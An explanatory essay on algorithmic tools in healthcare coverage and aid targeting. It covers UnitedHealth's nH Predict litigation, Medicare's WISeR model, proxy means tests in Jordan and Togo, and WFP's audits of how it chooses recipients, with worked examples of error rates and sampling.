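The dispute at UnitedHealth Group concerns a tool that may influence decisions without recommending denials. Its subsidiary naviHealth manages nursing-home care for people leaving hospital who have Medicare Advantage, private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled Americans. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, uses details such as a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function to find similar patients in a database of six million. It then estimates how long the patient will stay and when they will go home, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's 'Denied by AI' series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024).

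The health-news site STAT reported that naviHealth pressed its staff to match patients' stays to its estimates. According to an article reposted by the AI Incident Database, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3 per cent of the predicted days, then narrowed the target to 1 per cent in 2023. One case manager said naviHealth fired her for missing the target and for falling behind on paperwork. STAT's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI* describes the 1 per cent as an overall target, which suggests an average across patients. If so, a case manager with 20 patients, each predicted to stay 20 days, could allow four extra days in total. If one patient needed ten extra days, the others would have to leave a combined six days early to meet the target.

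UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict tool makes any decisions. In UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), its lawyers say that about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but may not deny it. They say the coordinators refer doubtful cases to one of about 122 medical directors, who applies Medicare's criteria to the individual patient without relying on nH Predict.

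UnitedHealth's account and STAT's could both be largely true. Coordinators decide which patients a medical director considers, so pressure on coordinators can raise the number of refusals even if every doctor judges independently. Coordinators also use nH Predict to help set the date of each review, although UnitedHealth says the coordinators' clinical judgement determines the schedule. Suppose a patient is predicted to stay 17 days. If her coordinator schedules a review for day 16, a doctor may find that she no longer needs daily skilled care, and her coverage ends. If the review is on day 23, she may get another week of coverage. The doctor considers only her condition in both cases, but by prompting the earlier review, the prediction may have shortened her care by a week.

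There is some evidence that a naviHealth doctor consulted the prediction. STAT reporters Ross and Herman found that a medical director cited an estimated stay of 16.6 days when asserting that a patient no longer met Medicare's criteria, two days before her insurer refused payment. This does not prove that the estimate caused the refusal, because her plan was run by another company that had hired naviHealth, and the director also said she had recovered sufficiently. But it is evidence against the claim that the software only helps with planning. naviHealth told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only", while its website advertised the money it saved for health plans.

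The patients' lawsuit now depends on a promise much like Cigna's. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide on care, and the plaintiffs say software did. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) left that question for later but required UnitedHealth to hand over relevant evidence. This includes documents on whether the company designed nH Predict to supplant doctors' decisions, how it evaluated, paid and disciplined coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did to oversee the tool. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins did not order the company to produce the source code or the underlying data. This is a sensible choice for judging the quality of human review, since the code could not show whether a manager had threatened to fire someone.

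Elkins also cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using the company naviHealth and its nH Predict software in 2019. Because UnitedHealth began using both at the same time, the increase does not show how much the software contributed. New managers with new targets could have raised denials without it.

On 1 September 2026, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer and extended the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence to 14 October, according to the same court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The amendment adds a defence based on filed insurance rates (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026) and has little to do with how the reviewers worked.

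### WISeR: paying the contractor from the savings

In January 2026 the federal government brought a similar arrangement into traditional Medicare, which had rarely required approval before treatment. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model runs in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, hired technology companies to check requests for selected services, including skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. Doctors and hospitals can seek advance approval or have the claim reviewed before payment.

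Software may help assess a request, but a licensed clinician must make any decision that Medicare should not cover it. This rule requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient. But the clinicians work for contractors whose income depends on their decisions, because CMS pays each contractor a share of the spending its reviews prevent.

If a procedure costs 6,000 dollars and the contractor's share is 10 per cent, an invented figure, the contractor earns 600 dollars when it refuses the request and the refusal stands, and nothing when it approves. An extra half-hour of a clinician's time costs the contractor money, and if the clinician changes a refusal to an approval, the contractor also loses the 600 dollars. A flat fee per case would still give the contractor a reason to hurry, but no reason to prefer refusals.

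CMS has tried to weaken this incentive. It adjusts the payment for quality, and doctors may resubmit a refused request as often as they like, so a careless refusal may earn the contractor nothing. But this safeguard depends on the doctor trying again. Spending would fall whether the contractors stopped useless implants or necessary ones, so CMS could not judge the safeguard by spending alone. It would also have to find out what happened to patients whose doctors gave up after a refusal.

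### What California and Arizona require

California already allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to refuse care as medically unnecessary. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, expressly applies that rule to insurers that use artificial intelligence, algorithms or other software, so Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would not exempt PxDx. The clinician must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. The software may not rely only on data about groups of patients, and the insurer must let the state inspect it.

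Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial on medical-necessity grounds before it takes effect. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source, whether a nurse or a computer. The word "solely" leaves room for a director to accept a recommendation after only glancing at the chart.

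An inspector with access to good records could catch a process like the one ProPublica described by pulling a hundred denials and checking who signed each one, whether that person held the right licence, and whether they opened the patient's file first. Fifty signatures in ten seconds would be enough to show a breach of either law.

Proving compliance is much harder. Neither law sets a minimum time per case, and an insurer could meet such a minimum without any real review by making the file open automatically and locking the "deny" button for 60 seconds. Every log entry would then show an open file and a minute's delay, even if the doctor had not read the file. The written reasons would help if they mentioned facts found only in that patient's history, although software can produce those too. To learn whether the doctors exercised judgement, the inspector would need to test the decisions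 themselves, for example by having other doctors decide a sample of the same cases from scratch.

State laws on clinician review may also give little help to the many Americans covered by Medicare Advantage or by an employer that pays its own workers' medical bills. Drozd agreed with Cigna that federal employee-benefits law overrides state-law suits over how an insurer processes claims under employer plans, unless the state law counts as regulating insurance. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed most of the state-law claims because the Medicare Act overrides them.

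### Why successful appeals are weak evidence

Critics of insurers often point to how many appeals succeed. ProPublica reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the chair of a House of Representatives committee, wrote to Cigna about figures showing that about 80 per cent of certain refusals of advance approval were overturned. She argued that if Cigna's other business had similar rates, PxDx was leading people to pay for care that their insurance should have covered.

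Too few people appeal for the results to show how often refusals are wrong. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to 50 appeals, and if 80 per cent succeeded, 40 refusals would be reversed. Even assuming that every appeal reaches the right answer, we would know only that 40 refusals were wrong and 10 were right. Nobody would have checked the other 950, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 4 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 99 per cent, if none were. Insurers in federal data for 2021 issued more than 49 million denials, and customers appealed about 0.2 per cent of them, according to PBS News Hour.

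As in Australia, the people who appeal are unlikely to be typical, and a patient whose doctor absorbed the cost may not know the claim was refused. A claim resubmitted with a new code may also be paid without being counted as an appeal. The success rate depends on which stage of appeal is counted, since van Terheyden lost his appeal inside Cigna but won outside it.

When 5 per cent of patients appeal and 80 per cent of them win, an insurer still avoids paying 96 per cent of the claims it refuses, including any it should have paid. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, told ProPublica about the temptation to deny everything and see which claims come back on appeal.

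## Cash aid in Jordan and Togo: households the reviewers never see

Cigna kept a record of every claim it refused, so an inspector could check a sample of them. A government that gives cash to poor households has no record of eligible families who never applied. Jordan and Togo used software to rank people for cash payments when there was too little money for everyone in need. Jordan added home visits and appeals, while Togo ran its programme by mobile phone.

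### Working out a proxy means score

*Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* notes that central governments often lack recent and complete data on each family's living standards. Many of them therefore estimate living standards with a proxy means test, a formula that weights traits such as family size and possessions. Analysts usually take the weights from a survey in which enumerators visit a few thousand households and record each one's spending and traits. A regression finds the weights that best predict spending from those traits. The agency then applies the weights to everybody else, whose spending it never measures.

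The formula often predicts the logarithm of spending, so that each trait multiplies the estimate instead of adding a fixed sum. With invented weights, it might be:

ln(daily spending per person, in dollars) = 0.80 − 0.12 × household members + 0.30 for a motorcycle + 0.25 if the head of the household finished primary school

A household of five has a motorcycle, and its head left school early. The household's score is 0.80 − 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.50, which converts to an estimate of e^0.50, or 1.65 dollars a day. If the cut-off is 1.50 dollars, the agency refuses the family. Owning the motorcycle raises the estimate by 35 per cent, even if it doesn't run. Without it, the estimate would be 1.22 dollars and the agency would pay the family.

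Even when every answer is correct, the estimate is uncertain. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) built a test for Togo from 12 traits, and it explained 48 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of spending. Suppose that logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.6 across the population, an invented figure. The formula's errors then have a standard deviation of 0.6 × √(1 − 0.48), or 0.43. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the households with an estimate of 1.65 dollars spend between 1.07 and 2.54 dollars, and 41 per cent spend less than the 1.50-dollar cut-off. The agency refuses them all, and a reviewer who checks only that the motorcycle exists and the sum is right will uphold every refusal.

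### Takaful's 57 indicators

Jordan launched Takaful, a monthly cash aid programme, in 2019 with the help of World Bank loans. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) describes how the National Aid Fund, the government agency in charge, chooses who gets the money. The fund first uses government records to remove households that fail basic conditions, such as having a Jordanian applicant and living below the official poverty line. An algorithm then ranks the rest by 57 indicators of income and wealth, and the fund enrols the poorest first until the places run out. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places. The others received a message saying they were "not among the poorest".

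The fund would not publish the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing", but it explained some of the indicators. A car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars (about 4,200 dollars) disqualifies a family outright. An older car only lowers a family's chances, and about a quarter of the families in the programme own one. People in a southern village told Human Rights Watch that they needed their cars to fetch water. Families who use more electricity and water count as better off, although a poor family may use more because its flat has no insulation or its refrigerator is old.

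One rule distorts the data before the algorithm ranks applicants. They may not declare expenses more than about 20 per cent above their income. The fund introduced this limit after finding that many people claimed high expenses and no income. Abdelhameed, who works in a coffee shop in Amman, earns 250 dinars a month and spends about 460, with help from siblings abroad. To declare all his spending, he would have to claim an income of about 383 dinars. He lowered his expenses on the form instead, but other applicants inflated their income. Doing so can hurt their chances of getting aid, because the algorithm uses the declared income whenever it is higher than its own estimate.

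Household size causes a different problem because the formula counts only Jordanian members. A Jordanian woman married to a foreigner generally cannot pass her citizenship to her children, so if her family has five members, the fund treats it as one person. This makes the family less likely to be selected and limits any payment to the minimum of 40 dinars a month. Counting only Jordanians is a policy choice, and a reviewer who checks her file will find that the fund applied it correctly.

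### Home visits, appeals and the official replies

The fund's staff visit applicants in person or by video to check what they declared. If a family who claimed to live in a tent turns out to have an apartment, the fund corrects the record and the algorithm ranks the family again. Like Australia's aged-care assessors, the visitors affect the result mainly through the data they record, although the fund says it considers extra support when a visit reveals severe poverty. Visits can also introduce errors. One couple said an interviewer on a video call asked them to show "something messy" to prove their need.

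Human Rights Watch does not say how the fund chooses whom to visit, so its report does not establish whether the fund checks refused families as much as selected ones. At least one refused applicant was due a visit. A local supervisor told him that the fund had rejected him because the visitor could not find his home.

Jordanians appealed far more often than the American patients in the previous section. The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022, and attributed them to tighter eligibility rules. If all 107 employees of the programme had worked only on appeals, each would have had about 934 to process. The fund says it responded to 98 per cent of grievances, but a response may only confirm the original decision. One woman with non-citizen children received such a confirmation, without a reason. Many others may not have known they could complain. In a 2020 survey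 by the fund and UNICEF, 75 per cent of applicants were unaware of their right to complain about registration.

The World Bank defended Takaful as one of Jordan's most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes. Its staff had found in a simulation with survey data that the method approximated households' poverty well, though the fund later adjusted some of the variables. The fund stressed that no single indicator excludes a family, apart from the bans on newer cars and larger businesses. Human Rights Watch had interviewed 36 Takaful applicants or their families. Their accounts are good evidence of how the formula can misjudge people, but not of how often it does. The fund would have to publish its error rates to show that, as Human Rights Watch asked it to do.

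Even a perfect formula would leave some poor households without aid. The International Labour Organization found that Jordan's social-assistance schemes, including Takaful, reached less than a third of the officially poor. Human Rights Watch therefore wants Jordan to replace the ranking with benefits for everyone in broad categories, such as children, disabled people and the old. The consultancy Development Pathways estimated that a modest package would cost 280 million dinars in its first year, less than 1 per cent of national income, rising to slightly above 2 per cent by 2035. Families would no longer have their wealth estimated, but some of the money would go to people who are not poor, and a destitute working-age couple without children or disabilities would get nothing from the benefits for those three groups.

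The fund has changed the programme before. Until 2021 a family's rank also determined the size of its payment, but the fund dropped that rule after complaints that it was arbitrary. The fund paid families with non-citizen members in the first emergency round of 2020, then restricted later rounds to Jordanian households. When Human Rights Watch published its report in June 2023, the World Bank was helping to refine the algorithm and expected to release an evaluation the following month.

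### Ranking people by their phone records in Togo

Togo had no register of poor households when the pandemic began. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency cash programme that first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé. The government identified these workers from the occupations listed on the voter roll. It then worked with the charity GiveDirectly to reach poorer people in the countryside, using a method that Aiken and colleagues designed.

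They used wealth estimates from satellite images to find the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. In September 2020, surveyors phoned thousands of mobile subscribers thought to live there and asked about their families and possessions, then used the answers to give each person a proxy means score. Software looked for patterns that went with low scores across hundreds of measures from phone records, including the number of people someone called, their calls at night, the phone masts they used and their mobile-money balance. The resulting model scored other subscribers from their phone records alone, and the government paid those it ranked poorest. The money covered 29 per cent of the people who registered in the eligible cantons.

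Much of the information came from where people made their calls. Predictions based on location alone correlated with the proxy means scores at 0.35, compared with 0.41 for the full model.

The government designed registration, selection and payment to work without face-to-face contact, so the main check on the ranking was statistical. Aiken and colleagues compared the people each method would select with the poorest 29 per cent in two surveys. Because each method also selected 29 per cent, its exclusion and inclusion errors are equal.

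| Method | Error in the rural programme (%) | Error in a nationwide simulation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61 | 55 |
| Poorest cantons | 67 | 52 |
| Lowest phone spending | 68 | 60 |
| Poorest occupations | 59 | 48 |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78 | 76 |
| Full proxy means test | no figure | 37 |
| Random selection | 70 | 71 |

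In the rural programme, selection by phone records identified 47 of every 100 people in the poorest group, eight more than selection by prefecture and 14 more than selection by canton. That is a real gain for an emergency programme with no register, even though the model missed more than half of the group. The advantage nearly disappears in the nationwide simulation, where a simple rule based on occupation does slightly better. The advantage may also fade with time, because precision fell by 10 to 14 per cent when the model or the phone data were about 18 months old, which removed most of the gain over geographic selection.

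The two columns use different definitions of poverty. The nationwide simulation uses what households actually consumed. The surveyors could not collect consumption data by phone, so the rural column treats the proxy means score as the truth and cannot show the test's own error rate. The rural 53 per cent measures how often one estimate disagreed with another. *AllotNet* sets the full test's 37 per cent beside the rural 53 per cent, but the fair comparison is with the nationwide 50 per cent. Even the 37 per cent assumes a freshly calibrated formula and a complete register, which Togo did not have. Errors of this size are common. *AllotNet* cites a 2020 review by Kidd and Athias of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, none of which had an exclusion error below 44 per cent.

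### People who never reached the ranking

The 53 per cent figure covers only people with phone records. To receive Novissi, a person also had to be on the voter roll, hear about the programme, register from a phone and have used the same SIM card recently enough to have a score. Aiken and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register and that 72 per cent of attempts succeeded. About 27 per cent of registrations matched no phone records.

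If these rates applied equally to the poorest voters and were independent of one another, then of 100 such voters, 40 would try to register, 29 would succeed, 21 would have a score and about 10 would be paid. The ranking would exclude 11 of the 90 people left out. This is only a rough guide because, as Aiken and colleagues warn, the real losses overlap. But a reviewer who rechecked every low-ranked registrant would still miss most of the people without payments.

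An audit of the ranking can miss unequal access in the same way. Aiken and colleagues found that the model was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But in an earlier survey, only 33 per cent of rural women owned a phone, compared with 71 per cent of rural men. Several people could register SIM cards through one shared phone, which would have helped some of the women without phones of their own.

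### Sampling the rejected households

An agency that checks only the people it selected can make its figures look much better without helping anyone it missed. For example, among 1,000 phone subscribers with the rural error rate, 290 would be in the poorest group. The software would also select 290 people, of whom 136 are in that group and 154 are not. Reviewers who check every selected person perfectly will find all 154 inclusion errors. If the agency cancels those payments without adding anyone, its inclusion error falls to zero, but its exclusion error stays at 53 per cent because the 154 poor people it missed are all among the 710 nobody checked.

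Checking a random sample of rejected households would find some of the eligible ones and show roughly how many there are. The margin of error at 95 per cent confidence is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of households in the sample and p is the share found to be eligible. In the worst case, when p is one half, a margin of 5 percentage points requires 385 households, 3 points requires 1,068 and 2 points requires 2,401. The total number of rejected households has little effect on the margin once it is much larger than the sample.

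Jordan turned down roughly 280,000 applicants in 2022. Suppose the fund had visited 400 of them, chosen at random, and found that 88 should have qualified. That is 22 per cent, with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the best estimate would be that 61,600 rejected households were eligible, with a range of 50,000 to 73,000.

To calculate exclusion error from this, the fund must also know how many of the households it selected were eligible. If 75 per cent of a second random sample, of 400 selected households, qualified, then about 90,000 of the 120,000 selected would be eligible. Exclusion error would be 61,600 / (61,600 + 90,000), or 41 per cent, give or take 5 points. There would be 151,600 eligible households for 120,000 places, so even a perfect ranking would leave out 21 per cent of them. The fund could then tell its board that about half of the exclusion came from the budget and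 half from the selection method.

The visitors must measure poverty directly, because recalculating the proxy means score from corrected answers would miss every household that the formula itself misjudged. Direct measurement is slow. Togo's national household survey covered more than 200 items of spending and took about three hours per household. Ten visitors each doing two interviews a day would need eight weeks for the 800 households in the two samples. They should not know which households the fund selected, since this could influence what they record.

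Households that the visitors cannot find threaten the result more than the sample size does. If the visitors reached only 300 of the 400 rejected households and 66 of those were eligible, the true share in the sample could be between 16.5 per cent, if none of the missing 100 qualified, and 41.5 per cent, if all of them did. Replacing the missing households with families who are easier to find would hide the problem. A sample of 400 may also include too few families with non-citizen members to draw conclusions about them, so the fund should sample such groups separately.

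Families who never applied will not appear in either sample. To find them, surveyors have to start from places instead of applications. In Togo's national survey, they chose 540 small areas at random and then 12 households in each. Households that gave a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that didn't. Some households may have refused to share a number, but the gap suggests that a programme that can pay only phone users will miss many of the poorest.

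### A queue that never rejects anyone

*AllotNet*, which Mark Nowak published in November 2026, proposes software that "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. The model is meant to use volunteers' choices in aid dilemmas to learn how much weight people give to seven ethical criteria. A planner then looks for the mix of payments, vouchers and food that meets the most weighted need per dollar, and reviewers decide on the resulting queue.

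Nobody has trained the model on real judgements. Nowak trained it on millions of responses from simulated volunteers, whose preferences he had set in advance, to see whether the model could recover those preferences, and it largely did. This is a sensible test of the software, but it doesn't show what people think is fair or whether aid chosen this way would help them. Even the test on real households in Kismayo used weights learned from the simulated volunteers.

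Nowak also ran the planner with a budget of $12 million on 400,000 simulated households. It found 272,508 that could not meet their basic needs, and planned aid for 109,650 of them before the money ran out. The other 162,858 got no aid, although none of them had been refused.

The neediest households did not always get priority. Of the 1,000 households that scored highest on the ethical criteria, only 384 got a plan. The main reason was cost. Helping a household of eight costs more than helping a household of two, but the planner gives the same credit for closing the same share of need in either. One household with 97 per cent of its basic needs unmet ranked 281st on the ethical criteria and got nothing. Another ranked 221,544th and got about 18 dollars in cash over three months, because only 6 per cent of its needs were unmet and the planner could close that gap for 40 dollars, including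 delivery and administration.

Nowak acknowledges that the planner "is not a poverty targeter". He suggests first ranking households by the ethical score alone, keeping the top 15 or 30 per cent, and planning only for those. That would make eligibility easier to audit, but software would then exclude at least 70 per cent of households before planning began. It also does not reliably reduce errors. In Kismayo, when the budget was a quarter of what was needed to close every gap for three months, keeping the top 30 per cent raised exclusion error from 23 to 38 per cent.

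A low place in the queue therefore amounts to a rejection if reviewers start at the top and the money runs out before they reach it. The agency could prevent some of these rejections by holding back part of the budget until reviewers have examined a random sample from the bottom of the queue. It should also send a dated refusal, with reasons, to every household still waiting when the budget closes, so that the household knows there is a decision to appeal, as a family does when it receives Takaful's "not among the poorest" message.

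## The World Food Programme: who answers for choosing recipients

In October 2025 WFP expected to raise about a third of the money its plans for the year required. Many of its country offices cut rations or stopped helping people they had already found to be in need. WFP has published an internal audit and an outside evaluation of how it makes such choices, along with its managers' replies. These documents show who answers for a list of recipients and who would notice if nobody had checked it properly.

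Responsibility differs between targeting (selecting people by need) and prioritization (choosing among them when resources run short). If a family loses its ration because the country office misjudged its need, the office is responsible. If the office judged correctly but had nothing to give, donors share responsibility because they decide how much to contribute and often what WFP may spend it on, as WFP's strategic evaluation (2026) explains.

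### From the village committee to the Executive Board

WFP's cooperating partners, the organisations that deliver aid on its behalf, do much of the work in the villages. According to WFP's internal audit (2020), analysts in the country office supply the data and programme staff carry out the selection. Since 2022 the country director has had to ensure that the whole process meets minimum standards. Regional offices advise and oversee, and a small unit in Rome writes the guidance. The Executive Board, on which governments sit, oversees the agency.

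WFP chooses areas before it considers households. It commonly picks areas at phase 3 or worse on the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, a five-phase scale of hunger, and when money is very short it may keep only those at phases 4 and 5. This step excludes hungry families in better-off districts without a reviewer ever seeing their names. The choice of area can also determine how much a family gets. Under WFP's 2024 plan for South Sudan, the worst-affected areas received 70 per cent of a full ration for eight months, equivalent to 5.6 months of full rations, while third-priority counties received 50 per cent for five months, equivalent to 2.5 months.

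People mostly choose the households within an area. Nearly two-thirds of the offices that answered the evaluators' survey said communities commonly identify who receives unconditional food or cash. In Nigeria, committees refine WFP's criteria and name the households. In Haiti, WFP uses a government registry that classifies households by vulnerability, and committees add households where it is out of date. Most offices in the Democratic Republic of the Congo use a scorecard, based on a statistical analysis of food surveys, to sort households into five levels, and communities may add local criteria. Of these programmes, WFP's programme for refugees in Jordan, which is separate from the government's Takaful, relies most heavily on a formula. A proxy means test ranks refugees who live outside camps, and staff add further criteria.

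Formulas take some pressure off committees. Committees in the Congo liked the scorecard because they could point to it when a neighbour asked why they had left him out. But people who cannot explain a formula will struggle to question it. In Jordan, most community leaders the evaluators consulted believed they knew how WFP chose recipients, but they described simple criteria such as family size and disability rather than the proxy means test.

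In Nigeria, community leaders who did not sit on the committees influenced the recipient lists, and the women on the committees had little say. In some camps, representatives refused to rank their neighbours by need, and WFP had to abandon the exercise in a few places.

Where a committee draws up the list of recipients, WFP's staff and partners review it, mainly to verify that the people named exist and meet the criteria. This review can become a formality even when no software is involved.

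### What the auditors found in 2020

The 2020 audit (AR/20/07) covered 2017 and 2018 and drew on a visit to Jordan and six earlier country audits. It rated WFP's controls over targeting "partially satisfactory / major improvement needed" and listed three high-priority and three medium-priority problems.

WFP's latest directive on targeting dated from 2006. It set no minimum for what offices had to record, so the auditors struggled to follow a decision from one stage to the next. Regional offices carried out no specific review of targeting and said their role was to give advice and training. The unit in Rome had two professional staff to cover the whole world.

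The auditors also found offices that knew little about how others had chosen recipients. One office could not see how a government partner had selected people for a safety-net programme, or who was on its lists. Another accepted a government list for school meals without checking it independently. This risked assisting schools that were not operating, as the auditors saw on a field visit.

The auditors concluded that WFP lacked assurance that it was consistently helping as many of the most vulnerable people as possible. It may still have been doing so. The auditors did not test the underlying data, and most WFP offices surveyed only the people they helped, so those offices could not know how others were faring.

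In its comments on the audit, WFP (2020) called targeting "decentralized and cross-functional in nature". This description is fair and helps explain the auditors' findings. Analysts, programme staff and partners each handled part of the selection, and nobody outside the country office routinely checked the result.

Managers agreed that by December 2020 they would establish a plan for monitoring targeting. They could meet that commitment by writing a plan, even if no office then measured its errors. Five years later, the evaluators found that WFP still did not systematically collect data on inclusion and exclusion errors. WFP had identified the same gap in its own review in 2006.

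### What country offices must now document

WFP issued new guidance in 2021 and a directive in 2022. In 2023, after allegations that people had diverted aid in Ethiopia, Somalia and Sudan, it launched the global assurance project, which covered targeting, identity checks, monitoring and feedback, partner management, and the supply chain. Three documents now set out the main duties.

| Document | What a country office must do |
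|---|---|
| Circular on targeting (2022) | Assess needs regularly, involve affected people in the design, verify eligible households, and monitor the process and its outcomes |
| Circular on global assurance (2024) | Keep a digital list of recipients, verify it every year, and justify and document its choices |
| Targeting assurance framework (2025) | Meet 16 benchmarks, which include having a targeting strategy and a documented structure for making decisions |

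Three of the 16 benchmarks concern partners, according to WFP's *Management response to the recommendations from the summary report* (2026). Offices must assess whether a partner can do the work and record the risks of undue influence. Their written procedures must state which tasks partners may perform and how to separate duties, for instance by ensuring that the people who choose the recipients do not also verify the list.

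By May 2025, 23 of 30 offices had the required written procedures and 20 had a targeting strategy. In a separate exercise for 2024, 27 per cent of offices rated their own methods "strong", 60 per cent "adequate" and 13 per cent "needs strengthening". The evaluators warned that the standards could become a box-ticking exercise, but noted that the 2025 framework places more emphasis on quality.

They also found that WFP had too few people at headquarters and in the regions to check whether offices followed their own procedures. In 2026, WFP expected to abolish four of its six regional targeting advisers and two of six related posts at headquarters. Managers have since promised to maintain "adequate technical capacity", without giving a number.

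### The 2026 evaluation

WFP's evaluation office hired the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi), a research organisation, to carry out the evaluation. GPPi visited five countries and studied two more remotely between January and May 2025. It conducted 301 interviews, held focus groups with 423 participants, surveyed 91 staff from 52 country offices, and read 42 internal audits of country offices.

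This design can show how offices choose recipients but not how many eligible people they miss. The evaluators judged that WFP's methods largely suited the circumstances and often reached hungry people. They acknowledged that the evidence was fragmented, and part of it came from staff assessing their own work. In the survey, 84 per cent of respondents said their office's approach mostly or completely fitted the context.

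About 39 per cent of the offices surveyed claimed to measure inclusion or exclusion errors regularly, but the evaluators could not obtain the data. Of the 42 audits, only the Mali audit had error rates available.

Jordan was the exception among the countries GPPi studied. WFP's office there surveys samples of recipients and non-recipients every quarter, so it can estimate both inclusion and exclusion errors. These estimates are hard to interpret, because a recipient who has enough to eat may have been ineligible or may be well fed because of the aid. Still, when WFP introduced a new ranking in 2023, monitoring and talks with communities revealed problems, and the office added filters to reduce exclusion errors. It later ended cash aid for 100,000 households, and acute food insecurity among refugee households did not rise significantly.

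The clearest case of nominal review comes from Haiti. According to WFP's evaluation, partners there had to register at least 125 per cent of the planned number of recipients, then exclude the extra 25 per cent during verification, regardless of the results. For a programme with 10,000 places, a partner would register 12,500 people and remove 2,500. It would have to remove 2,000 eligible people if the checks found only 500 ineligible ones, and would leave 1,500 ineligible people on the list if the checks found 4,000. Registering some extra people is sensible because a few will fail the checks, but it is a mistake to fix the number of exclusions before the checks are done.

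A 2025 audit found that the World Food Programme's Mozambique office had completed lists of recipients based on vulnerability, but that about 67 per cent of the people it assisted still came from government lists. The offices in South Sudan and the Congo sometimes reduced or skipped spot checks to save money.

Focus group participants generally supported helping the most vulnerable, but they often did not know how WFP had selected recipients, which made them doubt that the selection was fair. WFP still restricts this information in several places. Publishing recipients' names can put them at risk, which is a good reason to withhold the names, but that reason applies less to the selection criteria. Some Nigerian participants felt that any appeal had to go through community leaders, so they would have to complain to the people who had influenced the list.

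Even a fair hearing may come too late to get someone food. In the summary WFP (2026) sent to its board, the evaluators explain that once an office has set the number of recipients, bought the food and signed contracts with partners, it has little or nothing left for people who win an appeal. The invented agency from the first section could avoid this by holding back 2 per cent of its 24,000 rations, or 480, until it had heard the appeals. But 480 other families would then have to wait for food.

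### Evidence from the Congo, Somalia and Lebanon

The few studies that compare methods for choosing recipients disagree about which is best, and GPPi's *Who Gets Aid in a Resource-Constrained Environment* (2026) concludes that how an office carries out its method often matters more than which method it uses. An agency may therefore not be able to rely less on checks simply by choosing a more accurate method.

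WFP's forthcoming impact evaluation in the Congo compared selection by community committees with an extended proxy means test. The committees missed more eligible households, while the test included more ineligible ones. The test also covered more households, which may explain part of both differences. Communities accepted the two methods equally well. The test cost about 10 per cent more, not counting the annual survey that supplies its data, which costs around 1.5 million dollars.

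In Somalia, a study of a group of aid agencies that give cash found that data-driven selection identified food-insecure households better than community selection did. WFP then tried two approaches of its own there in 2024 for cash and vouchers, one in Baidoa and one in Dolow. According to ODI's *Enhancing targeting approaches to strengthen integrity* (2025), the aim was to test how far better selection could reduce diversion and capture by local elites. Because the approach differed between the towns, the effect of the method is hard to separate from that of the place.

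Better selection may also be the wrong way to address aid diversion. The pilots followed a 2023 United Nations report on people diverting aid after its distribution, and ODI notes that the problem is about power and politics, while most of the reforms have been technical. Even if WFP chose every recipient correctly, a landlord or a militia could still take a family's cash afterwards. An audit of how an office selects people could easily miss this, so WFP would have to ask recipients, somewhere safe, how much they had been able to keep.

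Audit ratings in Somalia also gave little warning. A WFP internal audit covering January 2020 to April 2021 rated the operation "some improvement needed", a relatively mild rating. Another internal audit, in December 2023, found insufficient evidence that the office was robustly selecting people by vulnerability.

The trial in Lebanon tested several prediction models as WFP reduced its assistance there. According to the trial's preliminary findings, reported in the evaluation, the models did not differ significantly in accuracy, and there was little evidence that any one model favoured particular groups. WFP might do better by combining the models and giving priority to households that all of them select.

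This is a plausible way to reduce errors peculiar to one model. But the models in Lebanon used the same data, so they would share any mistake in it. If a record shows that a family has a metal roof but not that a charity paid for it, every model may overestimate the family's wealth, and their agreement would look like confirmation. Reviewers could visit the households on which the models disagree, but they would also need to visit a random sample of those that all the models reject.

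As the evaluators describe them, these studies compare ways of drawing up a list but do not test whether having a person check the list improves it.

### Formulas and software from outside

The World Bank developed the formula that WFP's office in Jordan uses to rank refugees, and WFP, the Bank and the UN refugee agency have to maintain and adapt it together. Even some aid workers find it hard to understand. Some of the data, such as a family's chances of finding work, go out of date quickly, and the office cannot afford to update them often. A reviewer who sees only the result may not be able to tell whether a surprising score comes from the family's circumstances, an old record or the formula itself.

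WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE*, based on nine country offices in late 2020, rated WFP's own platform for managing recipients' data "major improvement needed", the same rating targeting had received. The 2026 evaluation found that offices used digital registration inconsistently and that WFP's systems exchanged data poorly, which limited the search for people registered twice.

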